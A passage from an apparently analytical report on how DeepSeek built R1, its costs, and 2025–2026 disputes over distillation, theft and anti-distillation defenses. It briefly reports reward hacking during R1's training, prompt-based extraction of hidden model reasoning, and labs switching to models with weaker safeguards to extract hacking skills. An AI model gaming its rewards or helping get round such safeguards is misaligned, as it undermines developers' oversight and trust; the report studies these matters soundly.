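and averages this over the group. Here ρ is how many times as likely the answer has become since the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so there is no benefit in making a good answer more likely beyond the upper limit. DeepSeek later set ε to 10 for R1, a loose limit that applies only once an answer is 11 times as likely as before. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. At 0.001, the penalty was light.

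DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems and 512 answers. The model's AIME score rose to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. Its answers became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek thinks V3-Base's training data already contained a lot of written reasoning in mathematical and programming texts, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened existing habits.

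DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, saved money, but a rival could have got similar results with the usual alternative, PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards, while GRPO uses the average reward from a group of answers. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning.

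### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more readable, conversational style, and DeepSeek trained V3-Base to imitate them. It then applied reinforcement learning with the same automatic checks as before, plus a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and added examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. Finally, it ran another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers for being helpful and harmless.

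| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | ArenaHard (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 53.6% |
| After imitating the rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 1534 | 77.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1687 | 73.2% |
| V3-Base trained on the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 75.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 92.3% |

R1-Zero's simple method accounts for nearly all of R1's ability on the AIME, but it leaves out much of R1's programming skill and most of its usefulness for ordinary requests. No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek had to use models as judges after all in the last stage. It used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, suggests that this was feasible only because the earlier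 stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

The fourth row of the table matters most for catch-up. A base model trained to imitate 800,000 written examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 78.1% on the AIME. A developer with those examples and a good base model could skip most of the work of building a reasoning model.

### What the $5.6 million covers

Investors were alarmed partly because DeepSeek's models seemed cheap. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in late January 2025, cutting its market value by about $600 billion. The cost figure that attracted most attention came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1.

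| Stage of V3's training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion pieces of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Learning to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed price for renting one Nvidia H800 chip for an hour, so the total is what a customer would have paid to rent the hours used in training. DeepSeek ran the training on a cluster of 2,048 of these chips. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster. In its last stage of training, V3 learned from the output of an early R1-series model, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model.

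DeepSeek gave R1's costs only in a later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip hours, creating the 800,000 examples and other training data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At the same $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000 on top of the cost of V3.

An outside estimate supports DeepSeek's claim about V3's training time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on that much text would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times what DeepSeek claimed for V3, even though Meta used better chips. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion, also about 11 times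 as many. Most of the difference in training time therefore probably came from the mixture-of-experts design, which other companies had used before.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, write that experts put the true compute cost closer to half a billion dollars. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 250 million chip hours, about 90 times what V3's training run needed, so it can't be the cost of that run. It is more believable as the cost of all the hardware DeepSeek had built up. The cost of developing V3 falls somewhere between the cost of the run and half a billion dollars. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's total compute bill for GPT-3 was about four times the cost of the final run. The same ratio would put V3 at around $23 million, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows the actual ratio.

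### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek reports using 2,048 Nvidia H800s for V3 and 512 for R1. The H800 was one of the chips Nvidia had modified for sale in China. DeepSeek also used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for preliminary experiments on a model with 30 billion weights.

These figures cover particular training runs, and DeepSeek has not published a full list of its hardware. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that DeepSeek started with 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, including weaker ones made for the Chinese market and some that Nvidia could not legally sell there. Liang told an interviewer that money was not a problem for the company but chip export controls were.

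The dispute matters for estimating how much DeepSeek could spend on research before its final runs, but it matters less for judging whether others could copy R1. Training R1-Zero and R1 used 512 chips for under 12 days in total, and many companies had that many chips.

### Why it took so little time

Adding reasoning to an existing model took relatively little compute. By DeepSeek's account, R1 needed about 5% as many chip hours as V3. To match o1, a company that already had a strong base model mainly needed to know how to add reasoning, whereas matching GPT-4 had required a huge training run, however much a rival knew about OpenAI's methods. A secret should be most valuable when knowledge is the main thing rivals lack, so it is striking that OpenAI's lasted only a few months.

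The demonstration effect explains part of this. OpenAI's charts showed that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment, and its AIME scores gave rivals a target. DeepSeek included the same kind of chart in its November announcement and claimed success on the same test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a post quoted by International Intrigue that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something" that already works, though he had an obvious interest in presenting rivals as copiers.

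But DeepSeek was working on related methods before o1. It published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Its R1 paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the final result leads a model to reason at length, but gives no date. If they found this before September 2024, DeepSeek discovered the central idea independently and o1 only encouraged it to move faster; otherwise, o1 may have prompted them to look.

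Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 at the same time as R1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists Moonshot's paper, subtitled "Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs", which came out the same month. Neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper. Alibaba had also released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by the end of 2024.

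This is good evidence that several teams could work out the missing details on their own. It is weaker evidence of fully independent discovery, because all of them had seen OpenAI's announcement, and Moonshot could also read R1-Lite-Preview's reasoning from November onward. These cases don't show how long the method would have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

Many of the methods and tools DeepSeek used came from earlier open research. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. DeepSeek generated its training answers with vLLM, a free program developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have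 Copied Its Work*. This view suited Meta, which was promoting open models, but it doesn't explain why Meta, with access to the same papers, had no reasoning model to release in January 2025.

Engineering skill helps explain why DeepSeek was among the first. It trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It also arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time, which was especially useful because the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold in the United States. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told a reporter, whose article UTS published, that many of DeepSeek's techniques were not new but that combining them successfully was "a remarkable feat". This skill gave DeepSeek a strong base model and let it run large experiments cheaply, but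 it doesn't explain why the company chose to focus on reasoning.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Hiring from the leader seems to have played little part in DeepSeek's progress, though it had mattered a great deal for Anthropic and Mistral. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. These American institutions included Google and Intel but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

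These numbers are less reliable than they look. They come from OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications that can mix up people who have the same name. The list of DeepSeek researchers' American affiliations includes Pfizer, a children's hospital and several medical centers. The data also show Liang moving back and forth between the United States and China, though published profiles describe a career spent in China. Mistakes like these would mostly add foreign experience that people never had, so the true share trained only in China may be higher. But the catalog would miss someone who worked for an American company without publishing anything.

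Zegart and Johnston also challenge the popular idea that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on o1. However, the o1 figure covers the whole team, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249. In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors and found that 145 of the 271 with known affiliations had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

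The study shows that a team trained mostly in China could work out what OpenAI had withheld. It can't explain why DeepSeek did so before other Chinese companies that recruited from the same universities.

Most likely, DeepSeek already had the skills, a suitable algorithm and nearly all the computing power it needed, and o1 led it to concentrate on reasoning. Withholding details about o1 protected OpenAI only until capable teams had run their own experiments. In 2019 Kokotajlo imagined a project that could hoard its ideas for years, but that project also hid its products. OpenAI was selling o1, so this case can't show how long complete secrecy would have worked.

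### How others followed R1

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers, while OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to train competing models. ChinaTalk reports that Liang emphasized a culture of openness in his interviews and wanted to prove that Chinese teams could produce "hardcore innovation". DeepSeek didn't release its training code or data, so anyone who wanted to repeat the whole process had to fill in some gaps.

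DeepSeek itself showed the easiest way to copy a reasoning model. It took six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had already released, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and trained them on its 800,000 examples. In its tests, the 32-billion-weight version beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on most benchmarks. Alpaca had gained little ability from imitation in 2023, but these models became much better at mathematics and programming, where the examples contained full, checked solutions.

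Other groups tried the reinforcement learning themselves. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (June 2025) cites Alibaba's full QwQ-32B and DAPO, an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It also cites at least six papers on getting good answers from shorter reasoning. DeepSeek had acknowledged that R1 sometimes reasoned far too long about simple questions, and outsiders were soon working on the problem at no cost to DeepSeek.

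These attempts also provided a check on DeepSeek's account. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told reporters that he could not be completely sure what DeepSeek had trained on. But in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, he says that other labs' replication attempts suggest the published recipe can work without material from OpenAI.

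Some followers soon spent more on reinforcement learning than DeepSeek had. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Shanghai company, trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 H800s, the same number of chips that DeepSeek had used for R1. This cost about $530,000.

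## Distillation, theft and tighter secrecy, 2025 to 2026

A company that sells access to its model gives rivals a chance to distill it, a risk that early strategy writers hardly considered. By 2026 the leading American developers and their Chinese competitors were in a bitter dispute over distillation, and the American companies had started changing their products to prevent it.

### What one model can learn from another's answers

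*Alpaca* left it unclear whether a student model gains real ability or only a manner of speaking. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that the student mostly gains the manner. Open models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style and followed instructions better, but they fell well short of it in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. People hired to compare the answers had trouble noticing the gap. The paper concluded that imitation can't remove the advantage of a strong base model, though developers with equally good base models can copy each other's behavior cheaply.

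Reasoning models give a student model more to learn from because they write out how they reached an answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Meta model, with 3 billion weights, on material from three commercial models, then tested it on school-level word problems and harder competition problems.

| What the small model trained on | Word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
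|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning greatly improved results on the easy problems but added only one to five points on the hard ones. A model this small may be unable to learn harder reasoning, however good the teacher's explanations are. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples from R1's development, did very well at competition mathematics, so a better student with more training data can evidently learn much more.

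Summaries of the reasoning also helped the small model, though less than the full text. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes a similar result from OpenAI. The company trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and those that saw the exact reasoning did better than those that saw a high-level summary. Hiding the reasoning should therefore reduce the benefit of distillation but not eliminate it.

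Distillation may pass on skills more easily than facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with teacher models that had been given a set of facts, a skill in combining steps, or both, and students that started with neither. It concluded that the students learned the skill but not the facts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher rates them piece by piece, which normally requires the teacher's probabilities for each word. Companies rarely reveal those probabilities, so the result applies only loosely to a rival that trains on ordinary answers it has paid for.

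Distillers also want records of a model using tools, which show the commands it ran, the results and what it tried next. Public evidence on how well this skill transfers to another model is more limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own research found significant gains in tool use, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected, but gives no figures.

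The follower still needs compute for reinforcement learning as well as a good base model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of this compute is used for the model's own attempts at problems, which another model's text can't replace.

### The accusations

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. According to Interconnects, the charge was that DeepSeek had got OpenAI's models to output reasoning that is normally hidden.

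In the version of its paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained V3-Base on OpenAI's output. It acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base could have learned from them indirectly. Copied answers can't easily explain R1-Zero's large gains during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on February 23, 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the three companies had used resellers that hide where requests come from.

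Anthropic attributed the traffic using network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its next model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

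OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month. Lawfare mentions a campaign of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he thought the resulting models were similar to the originals and cheaper, but could not do everything the originals could.

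On September 8, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

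Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the stated period had ended. DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025, which might explain some of the entries, but the list does not separate the versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory unreliable evidence of what R1 was trained on.

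Anthropic's September report, published the same week, gives much larger numbers than it had given in February and accuses seven Chinese companies.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
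| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The report says SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax had allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The report gives no totals for SenseTime or for MiniMax's later activity.

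Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used much of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. If that is right, some people based their opinions of Kimi on Claude's replies.

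### Replies from China

The companies have said little publicly about the specific charges. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded to American threats of sanctions in July 2026 by saying the accusations had no basis in fact or law. The ministry also pointed to Chinese companies' long investment in basic research and said that American companies distill Chinese models too.

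At meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to get Congress and the executive branch to work toward a common agenda.

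Some evidence of distillation doesn't depend on the accusers. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company reports and other documents, and Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026) gives several examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made from about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. They warned that relying too much on distillation could hold back original work and leave developers dependent on what the leaders did next. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages.

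These small, openly published projects show that Chinese researchers were routinely training on American models' answers, but they don't confirm Anthropic's account of secret campaigns. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who in 2023 had thought Chinese developers were well behind, told the Senate there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies.

### How much the exchanges helped

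Lambert estimated how much training data the February figures represented. He assumed each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, the developers of Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the stage in which the model learned from written examples. Moonshot and MiniMax therefore had enough material to improve their models noticeably. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter and were probably the work of one small team.

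DeepSeek's later traffic was about 80 times as large and took only two weeks, so that dismissal no longer holds. But Lambert's main doubt still applies. Researchers have often found that training on a good teacher model's answers makes the student model worse, and finding out which answers help takes skill. He did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' results, or that anyone could easily use it to gain months of progress.

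Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that examples from a leading model are an efficient way to start teaching a student model to reason, but argues that distillation is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. A US official, however, told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Chinese industry sources also credited better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

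Companies short of chips have a special reason to distill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. When a follower asks Claude to solve a programming problem, Anthropic's chips do the work, and the follower can reuse the answer. For this reason, Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more compute, and he thinks it is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

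Chinese companies also used Claude as a research assistant. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to help build training infrastructure, develop reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs. None of this requires training on Claude's answers. A capable enough product can speed up a rival's research just as it speeds up other customers' work. The early writers did not discuss this either.

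Anthropic had both a commercial and a policy interest in accusing rivals. It had long supported export controls on chips, and in February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for them, because Chinese progress might otherwise look like proof that the controls had failed. Its evidence that rivals collected Claude's answers is specific enough to be believable, but its logs can't establish the claim that Chinese companies would have been far behind without those answers.

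### Theft by insiders and hackers

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer involved hardware and software secrets, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors said he took more than 1,000 files that described Google's AI chips, the systems built from them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China and was involved with another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

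There is no public evidence that the files improved anyone's model. They might have helped a company design a cluster, but a rival would still have had to make or buy the chips. The case better illustrates how long a theft can go unnoticed. According to the indictment, Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began, and only because it learned that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

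The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the computers where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No rival model is known to have benefited from the theft. The discussions could still help a competitor avoid some failed experiments, and a company that used them that way would have no reason to disclose it.

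American developers have also accused each other. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's source code and methods of building data centers. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI because it did not show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but let xAI file a new one. Here too, no public evidence shows that any model improved because of the alleged theft. If one had, it would be hard to tell whether the files or the engineers' experience was responsible.

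### Stolen weights

By December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The weights of LLaMA and miqu had leaked, but neither model was at the frontier.

This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief copies the model and leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A developer that finds an intrusion may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did. A state that stole a model could run it on its own computers without releasing it. Theodore Hall, one of the spies who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, was not publicly identified until the 1990s.

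The absence of publicly known thefts may be only weak evidence that none happened. As an invented example, suppose there have been either three thefts or none, both equally likely at first, and each theft has a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years. If there were three, the chance of hearing about none of them is 73% (0.9³), so someone who has heard of none should still put the chance of three thefts at 42% (0.73 ÷ 1.73). If each theft has a 30% chance of becoming public, the answer falls to about 26%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it probably differs between criminals, who may try to sell the file, and intelligence services.

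The distillation campaigns suggest that the companies behind them had not stolen the models they were querying. If Alibaba already had the weights of Claude Opus, it could have run the model itself and read all of its reasoning. It would have had little reason to send Anthropic up to 3 million requests a day through thousands of false accounts. This does not rule out theft by others, including a government that kept a stolen model from its own companies.

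Theft could also be hard to recognize from its results. A developer with stolen weights could privately use the model to train another with a different design, then release the new one. To outsiders, this would look like distillation through the public product, or like good research.

### How the leaders responded

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start. Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning and then stopped, and Lambert thinks it probably feared distillation. By 2026 Claude also showed only a summary. Distillers could still extract the hidden text, because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and they found ways to make models repeat it. Anthropic's September report describes a company that made more than 12,000 requests to find out which ones worked. Most failed, and the company used the few that succeeded in a larger campaign.

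Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the three methods: limiting how reasoning can move between accounts, adding a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalizing persistent offenders with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

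Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said the filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said it had turned away significant revenue, which gives other companies a reason not to do the same.

A 90% cut may still leave enough data for distillation. Anthropic measured reasoning text, not exchanges, but if the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as the February accusation attributed to all three companies combined. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek needed to turn ordinary small models into good reasoning models. Harder tasks and larger students may need more, and not every exchange yields a usable example.

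OpenAI published its own internal test results on November 20. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The tests covered only attacks that OpenAI's staff knew about, and new attacks may succeed more often.

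Developers can also make their models' output less useful for distillation. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a teacher model reasoned normally, then rewrote its reasoning to make it poor training material. Two student models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, did worse after training on the rewritten text. When the teacher was instead asked to write unhelpful reasoning from the start, students learned almost as much as from normal text.

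The US agencies recommended something similar. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they advised companies to secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers or switch those users to a weaker model. A customer who was wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing why.

Anthropic has restricted some kinds of help for all users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which describes new measures that make Claude less effective at building frontier language models, including work on training systems and chip design. These measures are aimed at the use of Claude as a research assistant, which hiding its reasoning does not prevent.

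The most reliable defense against distillation is not to sell the model widely. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the public can't use. But a company that withholds its best model gives up most of the income from it. Other restrictions, such as hiding a model's reasoning, also hurt users. O'Shei argues that customers who run AI agents need to read the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

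Distillers can also move to another supplier. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude and another company's model because their safeguards were weaker. In the autumn, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported growing Chinese interest in Astra. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported a rush to Google's latest models after OpenAI and Anthropic had both tightened their defenses. Followers will lose much less if one leader stays easy to copy than if all of them become hard to copy at once.

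### Whether the defenses slow followers

By late November 2026, people in Chinese companies were saying that the defenses had hurt them. A researcher at a large company told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that data they could once get in one attempt might now take ten, according to unwire.hk. That is close to the lower end of Anthropic's estimate and comes from the other side of the dispute. Someone in the AI data business thought the defenses might affect Chinese models even more than the chip restrictions.

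The most specific claim is that people inside DeepSeek estimated the company's lag behind the best American model would grow from between three and six months to nine months if it could no longer distill American models at all. The claim comes from one source in a November 25 report by The Information, which the South Korean broadcaster SBS relays in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*.

If the estimate is right, distillation saved DeepSeek three to six months. That would be a large part of its short lag behind the leader, but even without distillation DeepSeek would be closer to the leader than any other company was to GPT-4 for most of 2023. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the US agencies' description of distillation as the core of what these companies do. But it is one anonymous source's forecast of the effect of a complete block, which had not happened, and DeepSeek's staff had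 no way to test it.

Chip restrictions tightened at almost the same time, which makes the actual slowdown hard to explain. On November 16 the United States announced a rule against renting advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad, and the rule took effect three days later. SBS reports that Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to chips.

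Chinese companies were also adapting. Several kept teams that worked only on distillation. One method was to give the same question to an American model and the company's own model, then have the American model criticize and correct the other's answer. The company's model could learn from these corrections even though the American model's reasoning stayed hidden. Employees told The Information that extracting a leading model's complete reasoning had become almost impossible. But a developer can't easily stop its model from explaining what is wrong with a customer's work, because most customers pay for that kind of help.

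## How far behind the followers were in late 2026, and why

Judging whether chip restrictions and defenses against distillation slowed the followers requires knowing how far behind they already were. Analysts disagreed about this in 2026, but most estimates fell between three and nine months. Some analysts compared scores instead. The best Chinese model scored 3% below the best American one in one ranking from that autumn and 28% below in another.

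Two government bodies ran their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), compares Chinese models with American ones in several fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes an earlier evaluation, in which CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

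Epoch AI has published several estimates of the gap, which are listed in its *Open-weight models*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Mint reports a comparison by Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models.

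| Date | Measured by | Models compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best overall, since January 2023 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months, 7 points |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | Tests in five fields, some private | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best overall, since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, 8 points |
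| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Tests in several fields | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier Claude models | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Questions about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
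| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best-placed model | LiveBench, a set of public tests | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | Index of many benchmarks | 47 against 65 |

Tom's Hardware describes Barry's result as a gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry measured only cyber skills.

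### Five results for one model

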